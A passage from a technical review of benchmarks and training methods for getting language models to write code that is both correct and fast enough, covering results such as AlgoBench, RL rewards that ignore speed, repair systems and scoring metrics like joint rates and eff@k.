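| Total out of 55 | 36 | 36 | 34 |

Neither prompt made a difference overall. GPT-4o's first figure is uncertain because a breakdown by kind of change gives 5 problems instead of 8, but even with 5, the benefit of reasoning would be only three problems out of 55. The same team, Song and colleagues, also found little difference in its AlgoSkill experiments on a larger sample of 270 altered problems, where pass@1 was 58.9% with a direct prompt and 60.0% with step-by-step reasoning.

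The two newer models did improve. GPT-5.4 went from 55.8% to 69.9% with reasoning and 70.7% with retrieval, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 56.5% to 74.1% with reasoning and 72.1% with retrieval.

Song and colleagues warn that retrieval can make models copy the old algorithm, since GPT-5.4's TrapRate rose from 19.2% to 27.5% with retrieval. But if TrapRate is a share of failures, as they define it, it can rise just because other failures become rarer. GPT-5.4 failed on 44.2% of attempts with the basic prompt and 29.3% with retrieval. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching TrapRate gives the share of all attempts in which the model reused the old algorithm and failed, which was about 8.5% with the basic prompt and 8.1% with retrieval. The evidence for harm is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose TrapRate rose from 3.6% to 30.0% without any gain in problems solved, though this result is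 based on very few problems.

A retrieved example should help more when its method still works on the new problem. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) found consistent gains from retrieving similar contest problems, which often share a solution method. AlgoBench instead retrieves a problem whose solution should fail on the new one.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations with 279 mathematics problems. Each problem was changed in two ways, giving one version that the original method could still solve and one that it could not. Showing models the original solution helped nearly all of them on the first version. On the second, it corrected many errors but caused many new ones, and most models gained less than five points.

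GPT-4o-mini had its highest reported OptT, 72.5%, and its lowest TrapRate, 11.8%, with AlgoBench's *skill-guided* prompt. Song and colleagues describe this prompt as asking the model to identify the change of algorithm, but the template gives the required complexity and names both the expected algorithm and the ones to avoid. The prompt therefore tests whether a model can write an algorithm that someone else has chosen. Telling the model which algorithm the grader will look for should also raise OptT directly.

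### Harder problems or slower programs

The fall in pass@1 is too large to be due to chance, at least for the newer models. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92.3% (48 of 52 problems, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 97%) to 55.8% (29 of 52, with an interval of about 42% to 68%).

The cause of the drop is less clear. A lazy segment tree is harder to write than a list of prefix sums, so a model that had never seen the source problem would probably also do worse on the variant. A set of altered problems that the old algorithm can still solve would help separate the effect of changing a problem from the effect of needing a new method, but AlgoBench doesn't have one. Huang and colleagues included such a set, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on their original problems, 95.0% on the altered versions that kept the method and 78.5% on those that needed a new one. Altering the problems didn't by itself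 lower o1-mini's score, though the versions that needed a new method were also harder.

Results by publication year suggest that memorization explains part of the drop in pass@1 between the original problems and AlgoBench's variants. GPT-4o's pass@1 on the originals was 82.4% for problems from 2020 and 63.8% for those from 2024. On the variants it was nearly flat, at 44.2% and 40.7%. If the newer originals were simply harder, their variants should have been harder too. Much of the drop probably still comes from the variants being harder than the originals, because a 23-point gap remained even for the 2024 problems, which GPT-4o is less likely to have seen in training.

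GPT-4o's results for each kind of change give the best available estimate of how many passing programs miss the complexity requirement, because pass@1 and OptT appear to cover the same problems in those results.

| Kind of change | Pass@1 | OptT | Share of passing programs rated optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint scaling | 50.0% | 43.0% | 86% |
| Static-to-dynamic | 31.3% | 26.3% | 84% |
| New objective | 42.4% | 37.7% | 89% |
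| Linked constraints | 34.8% | 29.2% | 84% |
| Average | 39.6% | 34.1% | 86% |

About one passing program in seven missed the grader's standard, a far smaller problem than the 60% of attempts that failed the tests outright. Some of the programs that missed the standard may also have been fast enough. The grader rated 86% of passing programs optimal, and correcting for its estimated error rates raises that share to very roughly 92% to 98%. Programs like the greedy ones for GT003 would also lower the share rated optimal without being slow. AlgoBench is therefore good evidence that these models often fail to find the new algorithm when a familiar problem changes, but little evidence that many of GPT-4o's passing programs were correct but too slow.

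## Why models write correct but slow programs

A model may write a slow program because it can't find a faster algorithm, or because nothing in its training or prompt leads it to use one it could find. The training reward may not depend on speed, or the model may have learned brute-force approaches from human code. It may also reuse a familiar solution that doesn't suit the problem, misjudge how long an operation takes, or give too little weight to a requirement in the prompt.

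### Rewards that ignore speed

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for code models. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and each program earns a reward, such as 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward to get that program's *advantage*. It then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

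Suppose a model writes 16 programs for the pair sum, of which 12 are double loops and 4 use the formula correctly. On small tests all 16 score 1, so the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from this problem and keeps writing the double loop three times out of four. With an added stress test of 200,000 numbers and a two-second limit, the double loops score 0 and the average falls to 0.25. Each formula program then has an advantage of +0.75 and each double loop −0.25, so training favours the formula.

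Small tests can even push a model towards the slow program, because the fast one is often harder to get right. Suppose 8 of the 16 programs are double loops and 8 use the formula, but 4 of the formula programs halve the remainder incorrectly and fail the small tests. Then 8 slow programs pass and only 4 fast ones do.

| Program | Number | Advantage, small tests | Advantage, stress test added |
|---|---|---|---|
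| Double loop | 8 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Formula, correct | 4 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Formula, halved wrongly | 4 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

With small tests, attempts at the formula have an average advantage of −0.25, so the model learns to avoid it. The stress test raises that average to +0.25.

The best evidence of this in practice comes from Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a follow-up to BigO(Bench) by some of the same researchers. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on about 1,000 contest problems, rewarding only correctness. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the share of its programs that were correct rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while the share that were both correct and in the faster half of a ranking of human solutions went from 22.2% to 21.1%. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so they could hardly penalise a slow program.

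Larger tests help only if slow programs exceed the time limit. When Chambon and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B on large tests, 22.1% of its programs were correct and in the faster half with a limit of two seconds per test, compared with 29.4% with a limit of half a second. Correctness was about the same, at 46.6% and 47.3%.

### Brute force, familiar solutions and hidden costs

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, tested six older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,651 problems in five programming languages. They also read roughly 30 failed programs for each type of failure. One program that timed out had to count the triples (a, b, c) of numbers from 1 to N for which a + b, b + c and c + a are all multiples of K. It tried every triple in three nested loops, which takes N³ checks.

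A little arithmetic makes the loops unnecessary. Subtracting b + c from a + b leaves a − c, so a and c must have the same remainder when divided by K. By the same argument b has that remainder too. Since a + b is a multiple of K, twice the remainder must be as well, so the remainder is either 0 or, if K is even, K/2. The program only has to count the numbers of each kind:

```python
def count_triples(n, k):
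    zeros = n // k
    halves = (n + k // 2) // k if k % 2 == 0 else 0
    return zeros ** 3 + halves ** 3
```

For N = 3 and K = 2 this gives 1 + 8 = 9. At N = 200,000 the nested loops would check 8 × 10¹⁵ triples.

The three loops directly translate the problem statement, which is one reason to expect models to write them. Brute force is also short, and it is probably common in training data because slower solutions are often accepted too. This evidence is indirect. To show that such examples cause models to write slow programs, researchers would have to vary the amount of brute-force code in the training data and measure the effect.

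A model may also recall a familiar solution that no longer fits the problem, as GPT-4o often did on AlgoBench. Many of the resulting programs were wrong rather than slow, so recall explains failures in general better than it explains correct but slow programs.

Another timeout that Nogueira and colleagues describe may come from misjudging how long an operation takes. The task was to add numbers to a list one at a time, reversing the whole list after each addition, and the model's program did exactly that. Reversing a list takes a single call, but the computer has to move every element, so 200,000 additions move about 20 billion elements in total. A faster program adds the numbers to alternate ends of the list and reverses it once, after the last addition, if necessary. We can't tell from the slow program whether the model overlooked the time each reversal takes or didn't find the faster method.

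Models find it hard to judge speed from code. Chambon and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B pairs of working programs and asked which was faster. It was right 68% of the time, and 59% on a set of pairs with closer running times. Guessing would give 50%. Many of these pairs differed only by a constant factor, which is harder to see than a difference in complexity class. But misjudging speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in BigO(Bench) the ability to name a program's complexity class was only weakly linked to the ability to write programs in that class.

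### How the tests affect the failures that researchers see

The share of failures caused by slowness varies widely between studies, mostly because their tests differ. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave 315 Codeforces problems to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt asked for a plan and a mathematical proof before the code, only one of the two models' 314 combined failures was a timeout. Jha and Jha conclude that the bottleneck is algorithmic reasoning, not asymptotic efficiency.

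Their tests can't support the second half of that conclusion. They ran each program on at most three public tests, with a limit of five seconds per test. Public tests are usually the small examples in the problem statement, which even the double loop for the pair sum would pass. Any correct but slow programs are therefore probably among the 316 they counted as accepted. By contrast, when He and colleagues used official verdicts, 30.0% of the models' rejected programs had exceeded the time limit.

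Timeouts were more common in Nogueira and colleagues' tests and varied a lot between models. In Python, Gemini 2.0 Flash timed out on 20% of test runs and gave a wrong answer on 18%. GPT-4.1-mini timed out on 5% and gave a wrong answer on 23%. Gemini's timeouts also rose with difficulty, from 7% of test runs on the easiest problems to 27% on the second-hardest group. Not all of these programs were correct but slow, since a logical error can also make a program run forever.

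Telling the models about their errors helped only a little. After two rounds of feedback, timeouts fell from roughly 8% of test runs to 6% on average across the models and languages, and compilation errors fell by about four percentage points. A compiler message often identifies the faulty line, but a model can't learn from a timeout which algorithm to use instead.

### Training models to write faster programs

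If models write slow programs partly because their rewards ignore speed, rewarding speed should help. Chambon and colleagues tested this by creating large new tests for 1,000 contest problems for training and 302 for evaluation. In their most successful version, a program earned the higher reward only if it was correct and ranked, on average across the tests, among the fastest 30% of human solutions. Correct but slow programs got the same low reward as wrong ones.

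The table compares this with rewarding correctness alone, using either the original tests or the new ones. "Fast" means in the faster half of the human ranking.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Correct and fast | Share of correct programs that are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 41% |
| | Correctness, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 44% |
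| | Correctness and speed | 46.2% | 31.3% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Correctness, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 39% |
| | Correctness, new tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 48% |
| | Correctness and speed | 55.7% | 39.6% | 71% |
| CWM 32B | Correctness, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 44% |
| | Correctness, new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 50% |
| | Correctness and speed | 70.2% | 50.4% | 72% |

Chambon and colleagues say that this training preserved correctness, which is true compared with training on the original tests. Compared with models trained on the new tests without a reward for speed, which is fairer, correctness fell by 4.3 points for Qwen 2.5 32B. It fell by about a point for the other two models, which is within the normal variation between runs. Giving correct but slow programs partial credit avoided most of the loss. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 32B wrote correct programs 59.6% of the time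 and correct, fast ones 36.3%.

Correctness also fell by 2.5 to 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems. For CWM 32B, a code model from Meta, almost all of the drop was on hard problems, where correctness fell from 29.8% to 25.8%.

The way the reward combines correctness and speed affects whether the programs are correct. Rewarding speed alone produced no correct programs. When separate rewards for speed and correctness were added together, the 7B model's correctness was only 35.8%, because a fast program with wrong answers could still receive some reward.

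Most of the speed gains from adding a speed reward came from constant factors. For each test problem, the researchers compared the fastest correct program out of 20 from two versions of CWM 32B, one trained for correctness alone and one trained for both correctness and speed. GPT-OSS-120B classified the differences in 174 pairs. The speed-trained model's program was faster because of quicker input or output in 47% of them, small changes such as tighter loop bounds in 34%, and a better complexity class in 13%. In a similar comparison, the fastest human solutions beat the correctness-trained model with a better complexity class in 22% of pairs. A manual check found that GPT-OSS-120B had judged 94.8% of the complexity differences correctly, but it could not classify about a fifth of the pairs, and those may include more of the subtle algorithmic changes.

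*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used an additive reward to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to improve programs over several rounds. In each round, the model saw its previous program, along with the program's measured running time and memory use, and wrote a new version. Over the rounds, the share of correct programs rose from 47% to 62%, and the share of human solutions that a program beat rose from 31% to 45% on average.

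Much of the gain in the efficiency score comes from the gain in correctness. If wrong programs score zero, as the low scores of weak models suggest, the correct programs beat about 66% of human solutions before training and 73% after. The results were also more uneven than the average suggests. The untrained model's program was slower than every human solution on one of the 300 test problems (about 1% of its correct programs), and the trained model's on 22 (about 12%). The trained model solved more than twice as many problems, so some of its slow programs may be for problems the untrained model couldn't solve. It also beat every human solution on 24 problems, compared with two before training. Du and colleagues measured running time and memory, so their results don't show how often the complexity class changed.

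Versions of the model trained on fixed examples of slow and fast programs stopped improving after a few rounds. Fine-tuning on human solutions had not worked in BigO(Bench) either.

The simplest change is to keep the ordinary pass-or-fail reward but use tests that reject slow programs. He et al. trained models this way with HardTests and report that they generated better code than models trained with weaker tests. HardTests passes only programs that are both correct and fast enough, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't show whether correctness or speed improved.

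### Measuring and repairing programs

Another approach leaves the model unchanged, measures how fast its program runs, and asks it to revise the program if it is too slow. In *SwiftSolve* (Singh, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 plans an algorithm and GPT-4.1 writes it in C++. The system runs the program at several input sizes and estimates its complexity class from how the running time grows. If the class is worse than O(n log n), the system suggests a change, such as replacing nested loops with a hash table, and GPT-4.1 tries again. The system solved 61.5% of 26 problems on the first attempt and 80.8% within three attempts.

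It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the complexity feedback. A model usually solves more problems in three attempts than in one, and Singh and colleagues did not compare their system with a model given three attempts and no feedback. The measurements are also doubtful. By default, the test input consists only of the number n, so a program that also expects a list gets incomplete input. The system rejects every quadratic program, whatever the size limit, although one of the 26 tasks is matrix multiplication, where just reading two n × n matrices takes about n² steps.

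Singh and colleagues attribute all 21 failed runs to inefficiency, 16 to time limits and 5 to memory limits. But they say a filter rejected some of these runs' plans before the system wrote any code, when there was nothing to run that could exceed a time limit. They don't report how often a repair changed the complexity class, or how correctness changed separately from speed.

In *EffiPair*, Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) ran a more careful experiment with newer models. Their system uses a model to generate three programs and discards the incorrect ones. It then gives the model the fastest remaining program and a slower one with similar code, along with a summary of where each spends its time. The model uses the differences to write a faster version. After two rounds, the system returns the fastest correct program it has found.

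The table shows results on ENAMEL's 142 problems for four models released between June and September 2026. The figures are ENAMEL's efficiency scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | One sampled program | Best of five | EffiPair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 65.3 | 72.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |

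The share of correct programs did not fall during the repairs for any of the four models, partly because the system keeps the earlier programs and can return one if a repair fails. In a version that did not keep them, correctness sometimes fell from one round to the next.

Timing information helped more than pairing similar programs. When the model revised one program at a time, information about where that program spent its time added between 2.2 and 5.2 points. Using a pair of programs instead of one, with timing information in both cases, added at most 1.2 points. Models can evidently speed up their code when told which part is slow, which supports misjudged running time as one of the causes.

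Hajizadeh and Jana measured running time, not complexity class. In their main example, two rounds of repair cut a program's running time from 899.6 to 100.3 milliseconds by storing six values in separate variables instead of a table. The repaired program appears to use the same algorithm with a much smaller constant factor. The method probably favours such changes because it compares programs with similar code, which will often share an algorithm.

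The method made no clear difference on whole software projects. On 125 SWE-Perf tasks, the patches improved running time by an average of 1.24% when the model compared variants of the same code, and by 1.21% when the system chose the best initial patch. In such projects, writing a correct patch is often much easier than finding a large speed-up. Chambon and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, SWE-fficiency, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved 4.1% of the experts' speed-up.

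### Can't find it, or doesn't use it

On many problems, Qwen 2.5 7B trained for correctness on the original tests could write a fast program but usually wrote a slow or incorrect one. With one attempt, it wrote a correct program in the faster half of the human ranking for 18.0% of problems. With ten attempts, it wrote at least one such program for 41.1%.

Training for speed raised the one-attempt figure to 31.3% and the ten-attempt figure to 56.1%. Chambon and colleagues take the second increase as a sign that the model learned new ways to make programs faster. That may be right, but ten attempts can miss something the model could already do. If a model writes a fast program 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce no fast program about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Training could therefore raise the ten-attempt figure by making the model write such programs more often, without teaching it anything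 new.

The same caution applies to complexity classes. In the 13% of pairs where the speed-trained model won with a better class, the other model's fastest program was in a worse class, so presumably none of its correct programs in 20 attempts used the better one. The model either couldn't find the better algorithm or found it very rarely. A model that succeeded with that algorithm in 5% of attempts would still fail to do so in all 20 about 36% of the time.

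The newer models in the ENAMEL experiment also do not always write the fastest programs they can. Taking the best of five programs raised every model's efficiency score by 6 to slightly over 7 points, with little change in correctness for most of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's default output, which always uses the most likely next piece of text, scored 60.9 for efficiency, compared with 79.0 for a single program sampled at random, although nearly all the programs were correct in both cases. Random sampling alone should not help that much, so the prompts may have differed too, but the model could still write considerably faster programs than it did by default.

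Explicit prompts are the other way to separate the two explanations. If a model writes the faster program once the prompt names the required complexity class, it could already find the algorithm, but the original prompt didn't require it. In BigO(Bench), naming the fastest class barely changed how often Llama 3.1 70B wrote a correct program in that class. The model could have ignored the requirement or been unable to meet it. AlgoBench's skill-guided prompt named the algorithm itself, so the model didn't have to find it.

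Those experiments used older models, and the 2026 ENAMEL results measure running time rather than compliance with a named complexity class, so neither shows how well current reasoning models follow an explicit complexity requirement. A direct test would give one model the same problems with no requirement, with a named class and with a named algorithm, and sample many programs each time. If naming the class helped, the model could find the algorithm but didn't use it by default. If only naming the algorithm helped, the model had trouble finding it. If neither helped, the model probably couldn't write the algorithm correctly, or the grader failed to detect it.

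## How to score correctness and efficiency apart

Comparing prompts or models in this way requires two separate verdicts on every program: whether it is correct, and whether it meets the complexity requirement. Three rates follow from those verdicts:

- The *pass rate* is the share of all attempts that are correct.
- The *joint rate* is the share of all attempts that are both correct and within the requirement.
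- The *conditional rate* is the share of correct attempts that are within the requirement.

The joint rate is the pass rate multiplied by the conditional rate.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 problems, writing one program for each. Model A solves 80 problems, 40 of them within the requirement. Model B solves 55, 50 of them within the requirement.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 55% |
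| Joint rate | 40% | 50% |
| Conditional rate | 50% | 91% |

Model A is clearly better at writing correct programs, but Model B more often writes programs that are both correct and fast enough to run on large inputs. A wrote 40 programs that were correct but too slow. B wrote only five such programs but got 45 problems wrong.

The pass rate has to come from tests that a slow program can pass. With only full-size tests and a tight time limit, A would score 40% and B 50%, which are their joint rates. The pass rate and the joint rate must also cover the same attempts. A joint rate above the pass rate, like some of AlgoBench's OptT figures, suggests that they cover different ones.

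### Comparing models on the same problems

The joint rate is a share of all 100 problems for both models, but the conditional rate is a share of only the problems each model solved, 80 for A and 55 for B. B may have solved mostly easy problems, where the obvious algorithm is fast enough.

To check this, we can compare the models on the problems that both solved. Suppose there are 45 of these, so that A alone solved 35 and B alone solved 10. The totals above are consistent with very different results on the shared problems:

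| | A within the requirement | B within the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 45 shared problems | 38 (84%) | 41 (91%) |
| Case 1: problems only one model solved | 2 of 35 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: the 45 shared problems | 22 (49%) | 41 (91%) |
| Case 2: problems only one model solved | 18 of 35 | 9 of 10 |

In case 1, A is nearly as good as B on the shared problems, and its low conditional rate comes from problems that B couldn't solve. In case 2, A is much worse than B at writing fast programs for the same problems.

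Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), who introduced EvalPerf in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, recommend this kind of comparison and use it for each pair of models. Gong and colleagues used it to check whether Kimi-K2.5 had the highest efficiency on DSEffi-Bench only because it solved easier tasks. Kimi-K2.5 still came first on the 131 tasks that six selected models all solved, so easier tasks don't explain its lead. But the lead was small, at 76.7% to GPT-5.4's 73.5%. When Gong and colleagues compared two models at a time and required a program to be at least 10% faster to win, GPT-5.4 won 42.9% of its comparisons on average and lost 25.2%, while Kimi-K2.5 won 39.5% and lost 23.1%.

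Problems that every model solves tend to be easy, and their number shrinks as models are added. With six models, only 131 of DSEffi-Bench's 1,000 tasks remained. *D2K-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can turn expert designs into fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs), also compares only the models that were correct on all 26 tasks. This removes the selection problem but leaves out any model that failed a single task. Comparing models in pairs keeps more of the data.

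### Several programs per problem

If a model writes n programs for a problem, and e of them are both correct and within the requirement, the chance that k of them include at least one such program is

joint@k = 1 − C(n − e, k) / C(n, k).

This is the pass@k estimator with e in place of c, the number of correct programs. *KernelZero* (2026) uses the same formula for GPU programs, counting those that are correct and more than p times as fast as a reference.

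Suppose a model writes ten programs. Six are correct, and two of those six are fast enough. Then pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and joint@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Joint@3 counts a selection of three programs as a success only if at least one program is both correct and fast. Suppose six of ten programs are correct but slow and the other four are fast but wrong. Joint@3 is then zero because no program is both. If a grader checked the two properties separately across the three programs, 80% of selections would pass because they contain a correct program and a fast one.

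Multiplying pass@k by the conditional rate doesn't give joint@k either when k is above 1. In the first example, it gives 97% × 2/6, or 32%, but joint@3 is 53%. Dividing joint@3 by pass@3 gives 55%, which is the chance that a selection with a correct program also has a fast one. This ratio usually rises with k, so the conditional rate should be calculated over individual programs.

There are two ways to average that rate over problems. Suppose all ten of a model's programs for one problem are correct and fast, while for another problem only one is correct and it is slow. Pooling the correct programs gives 10/11, or 91%, but averaging the two problems' rates gives 50%. Pooling gives more weight to problems the model solves often, which are probably the easier ones, so averaging by problem is usually fairer. It is also noisier, because some problems will have only one or two correct programs.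 According to *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), EvalPerf leaves out tasks on which a model has fewer than ten passing programs. That reduces noise but brings back some of the selection problem.

The n programs have to be independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases as n. A program that passes 18 of 20 stress tests counts as one failed attempt, not as 18 successes in 20 attempts. All three rates should also come from the same programs, because sampling settings affect the rates. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best temperature (the setting for how random the output is) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

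### Scores that measure speed

The three rates rely on a yes-or-no judgment of efficiency. The running-time benchmarks instead score each correct program on a continuous scale, and they differ in how they set its ends.

Qiu and colleagues score a correct program on each of ENAMEL's levels by

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t*),

where t is the program's longest time on that level, t* is the reference solution's longest time there, and T is the time limit, twice the reference's longest time on any level. A program that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0, however much longer it would have run.

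Suppose the reference takes 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds on the three levels, so the time limit T is 2 seconds. A correct program takes 0.4 and 1.4 seconds on the first two levels and times out on the third, so it scores 0.89, 0.43 and 0. ENAMEL weights the levels 3, 3 and 4, so the program's overall score is about 0.40. A program that passes the small tests but times out on a larger level still counts as correct, so ENAMEL can report a pass rate that doesn't depend on speed.

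*Eff@k* is the expected best score among k programs. If a model's n scores for a problem are sorted from lowest to highest as e₁, …, eₙ, the estimate is

eff@k = Σ C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) · eᵣ, summed from r = k to n.

eff@k weights each score by the share of k-sized selections in which it is the highest. For scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, eff@1 is the average, 0.375, while eff@2 is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.9)/6, or about 0.62. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the pass@k estimator.

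eff@k depends on the time limit. When Qiu and colleagues raised the limit from 1.5 to 3.5 times the reference solution's longest running time, GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 rose from 0.421 to 0.541, so scores are comparable only if they use the same settings.

Mercury uses human solutions to set the scale. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, define *Beyond* for a correct program that takes time r as

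(slowest − r) / (slowest − fastest),

where the slowest and fastest times come from an average of about 18 past submissions per task. They cut off times outside this range, give wrong programs zero and average over all attempts. They call the result a percentile, but the formula doesn't count how many submissions a program beats. If five submissions take 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 10 seconds, a program that takes 1 second scores 0.91, although it is slower than four of the five.

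Gong and colleagues found the same problem on DSEffi-Bench, where very slow solutions are common. With Mercury's formula, 46.6% of correct programs scored above 0.95. They therefore replaced each runtime with its logarithm, which lowered the median score to 0.74.

The three scales can rate the same program very differently. In the table below, the fastest known solution takes 1 second and the slowest takes 100 seconds. For ENAMEL, the table uses the fastest solution as the reference and has only one level.

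| Time taken by a correct program | ENAMEL | Mercury's Beyond | DSEffi-Bench's Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 s | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 s | 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 50 s | 0 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 100 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ENAMEL distinguishes best between programs close to the reference in speed, but gives no credit to any that take more than twice as long. Mercury's scale barely separates a program that matches the fastest from one that takes ten times as long. The logarithmic scale avoids both problems, but it depends on the slowest solution in the pool. If that solution took 14.5 seconds, matching the median ratio on DSEffi-Bench, the 10-second program would score 0.14 instead of 0.50. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that adding a new model can change the fastest or slowest time, and therefore every earlier model's scores. The logarithmic scale also gives the slowest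 correct program zero, the same score as an incorrect one.

DSEffi-Bench handles this last problem by reporting three figures. *Pass* is the share of tasks solved, *Beyond* averages the efficiency score over all tasks, and *Beyond|Pass* averages it over solved tasks only. As with the three rates, one figure is the product of the other two. GPT-5.4's Pass of 66.9% times its Beyond|Pass of 71.7% gives its Beyond of 48.0%. Pass doesn't measure correctness alone, because timeouts count as failures, but only 1.3% of the programs timed out.

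Du and colleagues subtract Beyond from Pass. In their 2024 tests, leading models scored about 65% on Pass and under 50% on Beyond. A model whose correct programs were all as fast as the best submissions would have no gap. But the gap is hard to compare between models. A weak model that passes 10% of tasks, always with the slowest possible program, has a gap of only 10 points. Dividing Beyond by Pass correctly gives that model a score of zero.

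If only time is scored, a program can score better by using more memory to run faster. The *dual@k* score in *BEST* covers both time and memory, but a low score doesn't show which one was the problem. A grader that sets separate limits for time and memory can report how many correct programs meet the time limit, how many meet the memory limit and how many meet both.

### When to use a requirement and when to use speed

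When a task has a speed requirement, a yes-or-no score is better than an average of speed scores. If a program must handle 200,000 numbers in two seconds, the double loop for the pair sum fails, but an average would let a very fast program for another problem make up for that failure.

Averages of speed ratios can be especially misleading. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is half as fast as another on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. Its average speed-up is (99 × 0.5 + 100)/100 = 1.495, which suggests that it usually writes faster code. The geometric mean is about 0.53, which is closer to what a user would experience.

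A speed score is better when there is no natural requirement, or when the programs all have the same complexity class and differ only in constant factors. This is common in data science code and GPU programs, where a twofold speed-up can save a lot of money. Because a speed score is continuous, it also uses more of the information in each measurement and can detect small improvements that a yes-or-no score would miss.

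Thresholds on speed are a compromise between the two. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of GPU programs, reports the share of tasks on which a model's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. At p = 0 this is the share of correct programs, and raising p shows how many of them meet a stricter speed requirement. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) uses thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.05, avoiding 1 because a speed-up just above it could be timing noise. In *GSO* (2025), a patch to a software project succeeds if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. *HPC-Bench* (2026) separately reports how often a model reaches the threshold and how large its speed-ups are.

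Like other speed ratios, these thresholds can't replace a check against a stated requirement.

### The case for a single score

Ranking or choosing models requires some way to combine correctness and speed. *KernelBench* argues for a unified score because one model may write a few correct programs that are very fast, while another writes many correct programs that are slow. Separate scores don't show which model is better. The percentage of correct programs that are efficient is also easy to inflate when used on its own, since a model that solved only five easy problems out of 100, all efficiently, would score 100%.

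The joint rate gives that model 5% and measures what a user with a speed requirement wants, a program that is both correct and fast enough. It is the best choice if there is room for only one number.

But readers can't tell from a joint score alone whether a change came from correctness or speed. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 65% to 80% while the average efficiency of its correct programs stays at 75%. Its Beyond score rises from 49% to 60% only because more of its programs are correct. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) cites strong results on Mercury as a sign that the model's solutions are both correct and competitive in speed. A high Beyond score supports that, but readers also need the pass rate to know how much of the score comes from speed.

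Averaging separate scores is worse than using a joint rate, because a good score on one property can hide a bad one on another. In *COMPASS*, Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025) scored three models separately on correctness, efficiency and code quality. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.2 for correctness, 35.4 for efficiency and 92.3 for quality, with a combined score of 66.1. A model with the same quality score whose programs were always correct but never efficient would have a combined score of about 64, so the combined score is a poor indicator of whether the code is fast enough.

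Correctness and efficiency need separate scores because neither predicts the other well. In the *COMPASS* results, the correlation between them was 0.655, so differences in correctness account for about 43% of the variation in efficiency. This probably overstates the link between the two skills, because a program that crashes immediately fails both kinds of test. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.503 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.809 for OpenAI's o4-mini. These models are from 2025, and the relationship may differ in newer ones.

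### A grading procedure

A grader who wants to know whether models meet complexity requirements can do the following:

1. State the requirement in the prompt. Give the complexity class, define each size variable, and say whether the bound is for worst-case or expected time. For example, "O(n log n) expected time for a list of n numbers, where n may be as large as 200,000". Make clear that faster programs are acceptable too. A general request for speed is a poor substitute. When Liu and colleagues asked models in 2024 to write "a fast implementation", efficiency did not reliably improve and correctness often fell.

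2. Test correctness on small inputs with a generous time limit. The inputs should include special cases and be small enough for a simple brute-force program to finish easily. For the pair sum, lists of up to 1,000 numbers would do. Record wrong answers, crashes and timeouts separately, as *EvoCodeBench* (2026) does.

3. Run separate stress tests on the programs that pass. Include inputs of the maximum size and inputs built to slow down particular algorithms. For a program that checks whether a number is prime, for instance, Liu and colleagues recommend large primes, because half of all random numbers are even and the program rejects those at once. Set the time limit so that a good solution in the same programming language passes comfortably and a known slow one fails, and rerun any program that finishes close to the limit. Check the outputs as well. A program that gives a wrong answer on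 a large input is incorrect, even if it passed every small test.

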